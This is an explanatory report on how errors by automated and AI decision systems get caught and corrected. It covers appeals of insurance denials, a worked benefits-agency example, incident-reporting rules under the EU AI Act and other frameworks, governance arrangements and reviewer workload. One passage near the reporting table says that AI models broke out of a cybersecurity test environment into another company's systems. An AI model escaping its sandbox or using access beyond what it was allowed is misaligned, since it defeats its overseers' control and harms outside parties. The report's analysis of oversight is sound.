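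Appeals reversed about 9% of all denials, but appeal and success rates varied widely between insurers. People appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS Health, while the share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene.

Appeals are rarer in the marketplaces where Americans buy their own insurance. Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024* reports that members appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims. Employer Coverage's *Prior authorizations are variable across ACA marketplace plans* (2026) cites a KFF finding that insurers overturned an average of 43% of appealed prior authorisation denials in 2025.

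The appeal rate may be low partly because people do not know their rights. According to MedCity News (2025), KFF found that only two in five consumers believe the law lets them appeal a denial to a government agency or an outside medical expert.

These figures do not show how many of the denials involved AI. In a survey of 93 insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, NAIC (2025), 84% used AI or machine learning. Among those selling individual major medical cover, 68% were using or exploring it for prior authorisation approvals.

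Doctors and insurers disagree about the effects of AI in health insurance. Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) cites a survey in which 61% of physicians were concerned that AI was increasing denials, though this does not show that denials had increased. Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025) reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade group, promised that AI would not deny care on grounds of medical necessity without a clinician's review. The National Health Law Program, a patient rights group, replied that the insurers' commitments "largely repeat existing obligations".

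### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Even if insurers overturn four in five appealed denials, the share of all denials that are wrong may be lower, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) examined a random sample of denials that 15 large insurers issued during one week in June 2019. Coding experts and physicians estimated that 13% of the prior authorisation denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules and so would probably have been approved under traditional Medicare. An earlier study by the same office, covering 2014 to 2016, found that insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed.

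The two percentages are compatible, although the years differ and the earlier figure includes refusals to pay for care already given. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 130 are wrong. Thirty of the patients with wrongful denials appeal, and so do ten of the other 870. If the reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they overturn 30 of the 40 denials appealed, or 75%, although only 13% of all denials were wrong.

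An appeal can also succeed because of new evidence. A doctor may leave out a test result, receive a reasonable refusal and win the appeal by sending the result. AHIP attributes the vast majority of denied claims to causes such as incomplete or duplicate submissions and services outside the plan. But the first refusal may still have been wrong, even if the doctor sent more information on appeal. In one case, a cancer patient waited five weeks for a scan until her doctor appealed with more information, and the inspectors' physicians judged that the original request had been sufficient.

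A low reversal rate can also make a system look more accurate than it is. If reviewers defer to the original decision, they will uphold wrongful denials. And appeals provide almost no information about wrongful approvals, because people seldom appeal decisions in their favour.

The inspectors' sample also provides real figures to compare with the invented chain. Insurers had wrongly denied 13% of cases overall and had reversed the wrongful denial in 3% of cases within three months. They had therefore corrected nearly a quarter of their errors in that time, mostly after appeals. Every appeal against a wrongful denial in the sample succeeded. Most of the uncorrected errors were cases that nobody had successfully brought back to the insurer.

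Raising the appeal rate would help, but it would require more reviewers. If patients had appealed every Medicare Advantage denial in 2024, insurers would have had nearly nine times as many appeals to decide. Stateline's *AI vs. AI* describes patients using AI tools to fight denials, which could increase the number of appeals. An organisation that bases its staffing on the current appeal rate could then face the overload that the RegLab signatories feared, even without a special process for AI.

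### From one successful appeal to a corrected system

An appeal can help people who never appeal if the organisation looks for the cause of the error. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes an insurer that refused to pay for a prostate cancer patient's radiation therapy because its system had misread the dates of an approval. The provider disputed the refusal with a screenshot of the approval, and the insurer paid and updated its system. This was an ordinary software fault, but the same steps would work for an error made by a model.

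Another insurer's system selected the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider and rejected a claim for $108. The insurer noticed the error only when the inspectors asked for the file, then reported that it might have affected 163 other claims. Appealing a small claim may not be worth the effort, even if the error that caused the rejection is widespread.

Suppose that 100 of the benefits agency's 300 wrongful denials come from back pay. At the original rates, about seven of those 100 people win an appeal. If the agency restores only those seven payments, the other 93 people gain nothing. If it recognises the pattern, finds all 100 cases and reopens them without waiting for appeals, it corrects about 114 errors in total instead of 22.

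For successful appeals to lead to corrections in the model, reviewers have to record why each one succeeded, and someone has to compare the reasons across cases. The software company must then change the model, and the agency must check that the change worked. NIST suggests analysing the type, rate and results of appeals, and whether people know they can give feedback. State of Oregon's *User feedback mechanism* (2026) similarly says that the official responsible for an AI tool should be able to promise that if someone flags a problem, "a human will actually see it, and repeated issues will change the system".

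Landau and colleagues regard a high rate of challenges as a possible sign of flaws in the system. A low rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the decisions are sound or that people did not read their letters, as happened with Michigan's MiDAS. Landau and colleagues also recommend an "off-ramp" so that an agency can stop using automation whose decisions prove too hard to contest, even after spending heavily on it.

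Appeals are especially poor at revealing rare faults. If one fault affects ten claimants and each has a 7% chance of winning an appeal, there is a 47% chance that none of them wins. The RegLab letter cites research showing that individual appeals correct systemic errors badly, and proposes comparing AI-assisted decisions with a representative set made without AI. The benefits agency could have caseworkers decide a random sample of claims without seeing the model's flags, then investigate every difference. Although some of the differences will be the caseworkers' mistakes (the letter cites a 44% error rate for human decisions on food assistance eligibility), a random sample includes people who would never have appealed.

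## Reporting incidents to authorities and affected people

When the benefits agency discovers that one fault has harmed many claimants, it needs to notify others as well as correct the decisions on their claims. The software company may have sold the same model to other agencies, the authority that supervises the company may need to act, and the claimants may not know what went wrong. Lawmakers have written detailed rules for notifying companies and authorities, but almost none for notifying the people harmed.

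Suppose the company installs an update on a Monday night. The update misreads a date format in the tax records, and by Tuesday morning the model has suspended 640 payments. It normally suspends about 40 a day, so the update probably caused about 600 of these. Suppose also that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems already apply to the agency.

### Noticing a fault that affects many people

The agency has an alert that goes off at 80 suspensions in a day, twice the usual number. A caseworker sees the alert on Tuesday morning, opens ten of the files and finds the same wrong date in nine, so she pauses the model.

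A smaller fault could continue for months. If an update added only 10 wrongful suspensions a day, the daily total would rise to about 50 and would not set off the alert. The fault would be easier to see in the monthly total. The agency expects 834 flags a month, which would typically vary by about 29 through chance, and the fault would add about 210. Real totals vary more because claims rise and fall with the job market, but the agency should still investigate an unexplained 25% increase.

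Article 72 of the AI Act also requires the provider to monitor its system after selling it, by collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its lifetime. If ten agencies each see five odd suspensions, only the provider is in a position to notice all 50. But it depends heavily on what its customers send. Article 26(5) requires each agency to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to inform the provider "where relevant". The provider would therefore be wise to ask for monthly figures in those instructions.

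The provider must follow a written monitoring plan. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The European Union's 2026 amendments instead require the Commission to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for new systems of this kind.

### What makes an incident "serious"

Providers have to report only serious incidents. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

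- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The main guide to this definition is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The Commission had to issue guidance by August 2025 and published the draft that September. After the 2026 amendments, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed it as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

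The faulty update is clearly a malfunction, since the Commission's examples of malfunctions include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. It also caused the suspensions, which would not have happened without it. It is harder to decide whether the suspensions led to one of the four harms.

If a claimant could not buy her medicine and had to go to hospital, the update would have indirectly caused serious harm to her health. The agency will not learn of this from its own records, so it may have to contact claimants just to classify the incident.

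An infringement of fundamental rights is also plausible. The GDPR, which protects a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, requires personal data to be accurate and restricts solely automated decisions. But under the European Commission's draft, providers should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", and the draft does not define "large scale". Its examples involve discrimination, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity, whereas the faulty update could affect anyone whose tax record uses a certain date format. The company could reasonably read the draft as calling for a report or not.

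The Commission's interpretation is hard to reconcile with the Act. Lawmakers put "serious" into the parts of the definition on health, infrastructure, property and the environment, but left it out of the part on infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission answers that the reporting duty covers only serious incidents. That argument is circular, because the Act defines any such infringement as a serious incident if an AI system's malfunction led to it. The Commission's practical argument is better. If infringements didn't have to be serious, authorities could receive large numbers of reports that require no action. A court might still decide that only lawmakers can add that requirement.

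According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the definition has also drawn broad industry criticism because its vague and undefined terms make it hard to build a reporting process.

The draft also excludes harm caused by unexpected mistakes by a system's users. This exclusion is fair to a provider whose customer misuses a sound product, but it gives the software company a reason to blame the agency's staff.

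The agency can avoid much of the argument over what counts as "serious", because Article 26(5) also applies before anyone has been harmed. If the agency has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. This duty would probably cover the faulty update even if the caseworker had paused the model before any payment stopped.

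### From the agency to the authority

Once the agency identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within a further 24 hours, the agency must take over the provider's reporting duties. Since the agency informs the authority itself, the provider cannot keep the incident from the authority by deciding that it was not serious enough.

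The company's own deadlines come from the EU AI Act's *Article 73*. It must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely, with these outer limits:

- 15 days in most cases;
- 10 days if someone has died;
- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which generally means one that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries.

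The two-day limit could apply if the company had installed the same update at agencies in three countries. The time runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If it runs from when the agency becomes aware, and the agency takes 24 hours to tell the company, the company has one day left to report. It can meet the deadline by sending an incomplete report and finishing it later.

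The company must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, even though it will want to remove the faulty update at once. The Commission's draft lists software updates and modified log files among the changes to consider. The company can send a short first report, keep a copy of the faulty version and its logs, and then restore the old version. Agency staff can release claimants' payments while the model is paused, so claimants do not have to wait.

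After receiving the report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a dangerous product off the market. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. It must notify the Commission of every serious incident.

These deadlines are too long to help the claimants whose payments have stopped. If the company takes 15 days and the authority takes seven, the authority acts 22 days after the incident came to light. A claimant whose rent is due in five days depends on the agency itself to correct the error. The report mainly helps people whom the same fault might harm later or elsewhere.

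Some providers report to a different authority or report fewer kinds of incidents. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose AI model generally reports to the Commission's AI Office. The Act requires medical device manufacturers to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because they already report injuries under medical device law.

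### What the voluntary standards add

Control A.8.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, "External reporting", requires a way for outsiders to report harm to the organisation. It does not cover the organisation's own reports to authorities. At the benefits agency, this could be a phone line that records why people call. Thirty calls about stopped payments in one morning would reveal the faulty update even if nobody were watching the totals.

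Control A.8.4 requires a documented plan for telling the system's users about incidents. The users of the fraud model are the agency's staff, not the claimants, so the agency's plan could satisfy an auditor without mentioning claimants. The agency could also leave out either control if it justified the exclusion.

NIST's framework goes further on this point, because its outcome MANAGE 4.3 includes communicating incidents and errors "to relevant AI actors, including affected communities". Including errors also makes it broader than the AI Act's duty, since an error does not have to cause serious harm. But NIST sets no deadline and refers to communities rather than individuals, so the agency might meet the outcome by briefing a claimants' association without writing to any of the 640 people.

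NIST's comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 reflects the difference in audience. It matches MANAGE 4.3 to the guidance on informing interested parties rather than the guidance on communicating incidents, which it matches to MEASURE 3.3, the outcome on problem reports and appeals.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has tried to make incident reports comparable. Its 2025 common reporting framework has 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the harm, its severity and the AI system involved, but does not require anyone to report. If authorities in several countries recorded the same details, they could more easily notice that one model was failing in all of them.

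The OECD distinguishes an "AI incident", which causes harm, from an "AI hazard", which could cause harm. It also distinguishes serious incidents from ordinary ones, and counts an incident as serious on human rights grounds only if it involves a "serious violation" or "serious breach" of the relevant obligations. The European Commission says it wants to align reporting under the AI Act with the OECD's work where possible, and the Commission's narrow interpretation of the rights category brings the Act's definition of a serious incident closer to the OECD's.

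### Developers of the most capable models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate reporting duties, aimed at dangers such as a model escaping human control. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, they must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice also accept fixed reporting deadlines. California and New York have passed their own laws, and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027.

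The table compares these duties with the others:

| Text | Who must be told | By when | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5), for deployers | The provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately (24 hours in the draft guidance) | Serious incidents |
| AI Act, Article 73, for providers | The authority | 15 days, or 10 or 2 in graver cases | Serious incidents |
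| ISO/IEC 42001, A.8.4 | Users of the system | The organisation decides | Incidents |
| NIST, MANAGE 4.3 | Relevant AI actors, including affected communities | No limit | Incidents and errors |
| OECD framework | Nobody, because it only sets a format | – | – |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Serious incidents with the most capable models |
| California | The state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Critical safety incidents |
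| New York | A state office | 72 hours | Safety incidents |

Several incidents in 2026 tested the European rules for these developers. In July, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

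By contrast, the AI Office had received no formal report from OpenAI about an incident known as "RubyGems", although it knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear on how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. The benefits agency's software company would face much the same uncertainty.

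### Telling claimants directly

Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the claimants whose payments stopped. The company informs the authority, which informs the Commission and perhaps an equality body. A claimant might learn from an adverse-decision notice that her payment has stopped, but the notice would give the reason the model recorded, such as undeclared income, rather than the actual cause, a software fault that affected hundreds of others.

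Sending reports to an authority makes sense for several reasons. On Tuesday morning the agency does not yet know which of the 640 suspensions are wrong, and if it tells everyone that their suspension was a mistake, it will have to take that back in some cases. An authority can compare reports from several agencies and order a company to act, which a claimant cannot do. The software company probably has no addresses for the claimants. If the fault is a security weakness, an early public announcement could help attackers.

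Confidentiality can also encourage people to report. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported this way. A software company might likewise be more open with an authority if its report did not immediately become public.

This argument is strong for near misses and technical details, but weaker when people have already lost money. A claimant who knows about the fault can show her landlord the agency's letter, ask for a late fee back or seek compensation. She can also tell the agency about harm it could not otherwise discover, such as a missed prescription. If the company waits for such facts to emerge, it may wrongly conclude that the incident was not serious.

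EU privacy law requires notice to both authorities and affected people. After a personal data breach, an organisation generally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. If the breach is likely to create a high risk for the people concerned, it must also tell them directly and without undue delay. It can use a public announcement instead if contacting each person would take disproportionate effort. The faulty update is probably not a data breach, because the model misread the records without anyone losing, changing or disclosing them. But the same arrangement would suit the agency, which has every claimant's address and can identify the affected payments by date.

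On Wednesday, once staff have separated the wrongful suspensions from the rest, the agency could write: "A software fault stopped your payment on Tuesday. You did nothing wrong, and we have now paid you. If the delay cost you money or affected your health, please call us." It could tell the remaining 40 or so people that it is still checking their cases.

If the agency restores a payment before it is due, and the claimant never heard about the suspension, a letter may only worry her. The agency should still check whether the fault had other effects. If the system also messaged her landlord or marked her file for fraud, she needs to know, because the false information could harm her later.

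### How many incidents go unreported

There are no meaningful figures yet on reports under Article 73, since the duty covers few systems before December 2027. Public databases give a rough idea of how many incidents become known. Stanford University's AI Index, drawing on the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so the increase may partly reflect more attention from journalists, and incidents that get no coverage, such as a wrongful suspension at a small benefits office, might never appear.

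In late 2026, the Commission still seemed to lack a full picture of safety incidents involving the most capable models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU. The request suggests that the companies' formal reports had not already provided this information.

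Medicine has better evidence on under-reporting. In 2012 the HHS Office of Inspector General estimated that American hospitals' internal reporting systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, often because staff did not think they had to report the event. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found a median under-reporting rate of 94% for harmful drug reactions. AI incidents may be even easier to miss, since patients usually know they took a drug, but claimants may not know that a model scored their claims.

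A low reporting rate matters less when a fault affects many agencies. Suppose each agency affected by a faulty update has a 14% chance of reporting it. If the update affects only one agency, the authority will probably never hear of it. If it affects 20 agencies and they decide independently, there is a 95% chance that at least one reports. The authority would then learn that the fault exists, though not how many people it has harmed. But agencies that follow the same guidance do not decide independently. If all 20 conclude that a few hundred suspensions are not "large scale", the authority may receive no reports.

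## How governance affects the quality of oversight

A caseworker who spots a fault in a model needs time to investigate it and someone who will act on her report. Her managers decide whether she has either. The standards therefore also cover governance, meaning who is accountable for an AI system and how reports of problems reach that person. Researchers know much less about which governance arrangements work than about the mistakes individual reviewers make.

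### A signature for the risk

Before a US federal agency deploys high-impact AI, it must complete an impact assessment, and someone must sign the assessment to accept the risk. In memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to assign this responsibility to trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level". It encourages agencies to choose officials who are also responsible for the AI's intended results.

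Having one person sign the assessment gives that person a reason to read it closely, because investigators will know whom to ask if the system does harm. Without a signature, everyone on a project can assume that somebody else has checked. Who signs also matters. The head of the fraud team is the obvious candidate at the benefits agency because she knows the system well. But her superiors probably judge her on how much fraud she prevents, so she gains from a prompt launch and loses little when the model suspends an honest claimant's benefits. If she also can't hire more caseworkers, she is accepting a risk that only people above her could reduce.

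M-25-21 requires each agency to have a Chief AI Officer. An existing official, such as the chief information officer, can fill the role if they have significant expertise in AI. The Chief AI Officer decides how the agency identifies high-impact uses, keeps a central record of them and oversees compliance, but must also promote the adoption of AI. An officer whose superiors want more AI may find promoting adoption easier than carrying out the oversight duties.

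Large agencies must also have a governance board, which could correct for this. A deputy secretary or equivalent chairs it, the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair, and the members include officials responsible for legal advice, privacy, civil rights and budgets. The board's job is to "coordinate and govern" AI issues. OMB does not require the board to approve individual systems, so it could meet regularly without discussing the fraud model.

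ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to get approval from designated managers for the risks that remain after it applies its controls. Clause 5.1, on leadership, requires top management to provide resources and build the standard's requirements into the organisation's ordinary processes. An auditor can ask to see the approval, but the organisation decides how senior the managers have to be.

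Article 17 of the AI Act, which applies to the software company but not to the agency, requires an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. *prEN 18286*, CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft standard, specifies that the provider must assign one specific role to oversee the risk management system and approve risk controls. The provider must also define who has decision-making authority over each AI system, and it remains responsible for any work it outsources. The company can't opt out of these clauses. ISO/IEC 42001 lets providers choose from a list of controls, but the drafters were not allowed to offer that choice, as Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

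### Responsibility without control

Naming a person can also direct blame at the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

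One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although the control room's design had misled them.

Elish worked from historical cases, so her research shows that blame can fall this way but not how often it does. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites a similar worry that, in medicine, doctors and the patients who take part in decisions could become scapegoats for an opaque system.

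The benefits agency records the caseworker's name on every flag she confirms. If she confirms a wrong one, an investigator will trace the error to her long before tracing it to the budget meeting that set the number of caseworkers. The agency could reduce this risk by requiring whoever sets the staffing level and the model's threshold to sign a statement accepting responsibility for the consequences of both. The caseworker would still be accountable for carelessness, but not for failing to complete reviews that nobody could have done in the time available.

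### Who checks the assessment

M-25-21 requires an independent review before anyone accepts the risk of an AI system. The reviewer works in the same agency but must not have been involved in developing the system. The reviewer looks for concerns or gaps in the impact assessment, and the agency must record the reviewer's comments and show them to the official who will sign the risk acceptance.

The official who signs can't later claim that nobody raised the problem. But OMB does not require a reply to the reviewer's comments, and the official can sign even if the reviewer thinks the system is unsafe. OMB's wording also allows the reviewer to work for the same director as the development team, which could discourage her from objecting. The older memorandum, M-24-10, required more of the independent evaluation, which had to check that the system worked as intended and that its expected benefits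 outweighed its potential risks.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a different kind of independent check, the internal audit. Under clause 9.2, the organisation must run these audits at planned intervals and choose auditors so that the process stays objective and impartial. An internal auditor checks whether people follow the standard and the organisation's own rules. If the benefits agency's procedure requires three minutes of review per flag and the logs show one, the auditor can report a nonconformity. She has much less to object to if the procedure requires only one minute, even though that may be too short to catch anything.

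### Ten reviewers or four

The invented agency has handled about 40 flags a day so far. Suppose a national agency adopts the same model and gets 1,200. A quick check of each flag against the claimant's file takes three minutes:

**1,200 flags × 3 minutes = 3,600 minutes = 60 hours a day**

After breaks, meetings and record-keeping, each reviewer has six usable hours, so the agency needs ten reviewers. If people are away on 15% of working days, it needs twelve on the payroll.

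The agency funds four. They have 24 hours a day between them, and can either check every flag in less time or check fewer flags properly:

| | Ten reviewers | Four, checking every flag | Four, taking three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per flag | 3 minutes | 72 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Flags checked per day | 1,200 | 1,200 | 480 |
| Flags left over per day | 0 | 0 | 720 |
| Backlog after 20 working days | 0 | 0 | 14,400 |

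Four reviewers could spend three minutes on each flag and reach 40% of them, or spend 72 seconds on each and reach them all. Either option could correct more errors. Suppose a reviewer with three minutes catches 60% of the wrong flags they review. The slower option then catches 24% of all wrong flags, so the faster one corrects more if a reviewer with 72 seconds still catches over 24%.

A backlog and hurried reviews look very different to management. A backlog of 14,400 files appears in every monthly report, and someone has to explain it. When reviewers have 72 seconds per flag, the same report shows that staff reviewed 100% of flags. An agency short of money therefore has a reason to prefer hurried reviews, whether or not they correct more errors.

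The agency could instead raise the model's threshold until it produces 480 flags a day, and accept that some fraud will go unnoticed. Or it could suspend payments only after a review, so that the agency loses money during the backlog rather than the claimants. In both cases, the agency bears the loss from a staff shortage that it chose.

None of the standards sets a ratio of reviewers to flags. M-25-21 calls for "appropriate resources", and ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to determine and provide the resources its management system needs. The draft of EN 18286 is a little more specific and lists "time" among the resources a provider must take into account, but this requirement applies to the software company's quality management system, not the agency's caseworkers.

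### What a target rewards

With four reviewers and 1,200 flags, each reviewer must clear 50 an hour. A manager could easily make that number a target.

Suppose it takes one minute to confirm a flag and six to lift a suspension, because the reviewer has to write reasons and release the payment. A reviewer who clears exactly 50 flags in an hour has time to lift two suspensions:

**48 × 1 minute + 2 × 6 minutes = 60 minutes**

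A reviewer who lifts more than 4% of the flags misses her target, even if her judgement is good and although about 71% of this model's flags are wrong. The target has the same effect as an instruction to agree with the model, though nobody gave her one.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* warns about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly rather than questioning them. Managers could instead judge reviewers by blind rechecks of a sample of their decisions, so that reviewers score well for being right, whether or not they agreed with the model. An agency that did this would have to pay for the rechecking, and should allow more time for flags that take longer to resolve.

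The standards barely address volume targets. CEN-CENELEC's draft EN 18286 requires providers to set measurable objectives for meeting the regulatory requirements, so a quality manager at the software company could set an accuracy objective to counterbalance the sales department's deadline. The agency's caseworkers have no such objective unless their managers adopt one.

### Experiments on accountability, workload and time

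Researchers have tested some of these causes in laboratories, mostly with tasks far removed from a benefits office.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) tested the effect of accountability by giving students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong, and varying what the students would have to answer for afterwards. Students accountable for their overall performance or for their accuracy missed fewer events that the aid had failed to report, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had earlier tested 25 professional pilots in a simulator. Making them accountable had no significant effect, though pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors. The sample was small, and professional pilots may feel responsible whatever an experimenter tells them. The two studies suggest that accountability can help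 people who would otherwise not care much about the result, but requiring a signature may change little for staff who already take the work seriously.

The evidence on workload also conflicts. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) asked people to watch an automated system for failures while doing two other tasks. When the system had been consistently reliable, they caught about a third of its failures. People whose only task was to watch the system caught nearly all of them. But David Lyell and colleagues (2017) found no effect of workload when 120 medical students prescribed drugs using software that sometimes failed to warn them of an error. Software that failed to warn them raised the rate of missed errors by 33 percentage points in simple cases and 27 in complex ones. Interruptions made no clear difference either.

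One explanation is that the first experiment made people divide their attention between tasks, while the second only made a single task harder. If so, a caseworker who also answers the phone would be at greater risk than one who has difficult files but can finish each before starting the next. This explanation is a guess, because the participants and tasks also differed.

Time limits have a more consistent effect. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) had people predict students' grades with help from an AI and gave them between 10 and 25 seconds per prediction. With more time, they followed the AI less often when it was wrong. The best evidence from a real workplace is a study by Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017), which didn't involve AI. They studied US patent examiners, who spend about 19 hours on an average application and are allowed less time after each promotion. As the same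 examiners moved through several promotions and their time shrank, they searched less thoroughly and granted more patents, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Promotions change other things too, but the pattern is hard to explain without the loss of time.

The evidence is thinnest for the arrangements the standards emphasise most. Researchers do not appear to have run an experiment that randomly assigned some organisations, but not others, a governance board, an independent reviewer or a reporting line. The argument for these arrangements rests on reasoning about incentives and on case studies, usually of disasters. Case studies can show how a warning got lost, but they rarely include organisations that had the same structure and never failed.

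### Getting a warning to the top

*Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct individual outputs. In the systemic layer, people look at many outputs together and can retrain the model or change how staff use it. In the compliance layer, people enforce laws and contracts. At the benefits agency, the caseworker would work in the real-time layer, the software company's engineers in the systemic layer and a compliance officer in the compliance layer.

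The framework is most useful for working out what information has to pass between the layers, such as a caseworker's report to the engineers that the model keeps misreading the same date. The researchers applied a template based on the framework to four examples, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring example, they found that two people with formal oversight roles might each leave the job to the other. They have not tested whether organisations that fill in the template catch more errors.

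A long chain of command loses warnings even if everyone in it is fairly conscientious. Suppose a caseworker's warning has to pass through four managers, and each has a 70% chance of passing it on. The warning has a 24% chance of reaching the top (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Suppose she can also write to a compliance officer who reports to the board, and that route has only two such steps. Its chance of success is 49%. If she uses both routes and they fail independently, the chance that the warning gets through rises to about 61%.

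ISO/IEC 42001 requires a management review, in clause 9.3, that brings problems to top management's attention. At planned intervals, top management must consider audit results, trends in nonconformities and monitoring results, and keep a record of the review. However, the people who summarize this information for the review still decide how serious the problems sound.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, warnings failed even when they got quite far. From 2015, the government compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax office records. It often spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, much as MiDAS did with quarterly wages in Michigan, and demanded repayment if the average was higher than a person had declared for the fortnight. People with irregular work could appear to owe money when they owed none. Like MiDAS, the scheme was simple automation,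 so M-25-21 and the AI Act would probably not cover it.

A royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found a series of warnings:

- In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way was not consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left out the need to change the law.
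- In 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that the averages did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, which would have led to a more public ruling, and carried on.
- In the same year, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department about what she saw in the files. The scheme continued.
- In 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that the method was unlawful. Officials never asked for the final version.

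The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019. When a federal judge approved a settlement in 2021, he said the government had claimed over A$1.7 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people.

The departments already had several escalation routes, including in-house lawyers, a tribunal and an open invitation for staff to raise concerns, and Taylor's warning reached the top of her department. But the people who received a warning had no obligation to answer it, or to pause the scheme while they found out whether it was true. An agency could require a written reply within ten working days and send unanswered warnings to somebody outside the programme. One case can't prove that this would have stopped Robodebt, since officials determined to keep a scheme can also reject warnings in writing. A written dismissal of legal advice would still have been harder to overlook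 than an unfinished draft.

### Protecting the person who objects

A caseworker is less likely to report a fault if she expects her manager to punish her for reporting it. Control A.3.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system. The guidance on the control recommends anonymous or confidential reports, qualified people to investigate them, a way to escalate to management, and protection against reprisals. Because these are recommendations, an organisation might satisfy the control with a shared email address that the head of the fraud team reads.

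M-25-21 has no clause on staff who object. General whistleblower law protects federal employees who disclose wrongdoing such as illegality or gross mismanagement, but it may not cover a caseworker who says that 72 seconds is too short, because she may only be disagreeing with a policy. Protection also helps only those who decide to speak up. The agency could learn more by asking every caseworker once a month which kinds of flag she distrusts, because nobody would stand out by answering.

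### The power to stop, and the waiver

An organisation also has to decide who can stop a system, and for how many cases. In a hospital example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a radiologist can override one result, a governance committee can limit the AI to certain patients, and the clinical lead can suspend its use for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. This division is sensible because the radiologist sees one scan at a time, while the committee sees the trend. But if the committee meets every three months, someone has to be able to act between meetings.

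M-25-21 requires a high-impact system to have, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. But OMB does not name the official who must order a stop when a system does not meet the minimum practices. If an agency doesn't name one either, its staff may all agree that a system should stop without anyone believing they have the authority to stop it.

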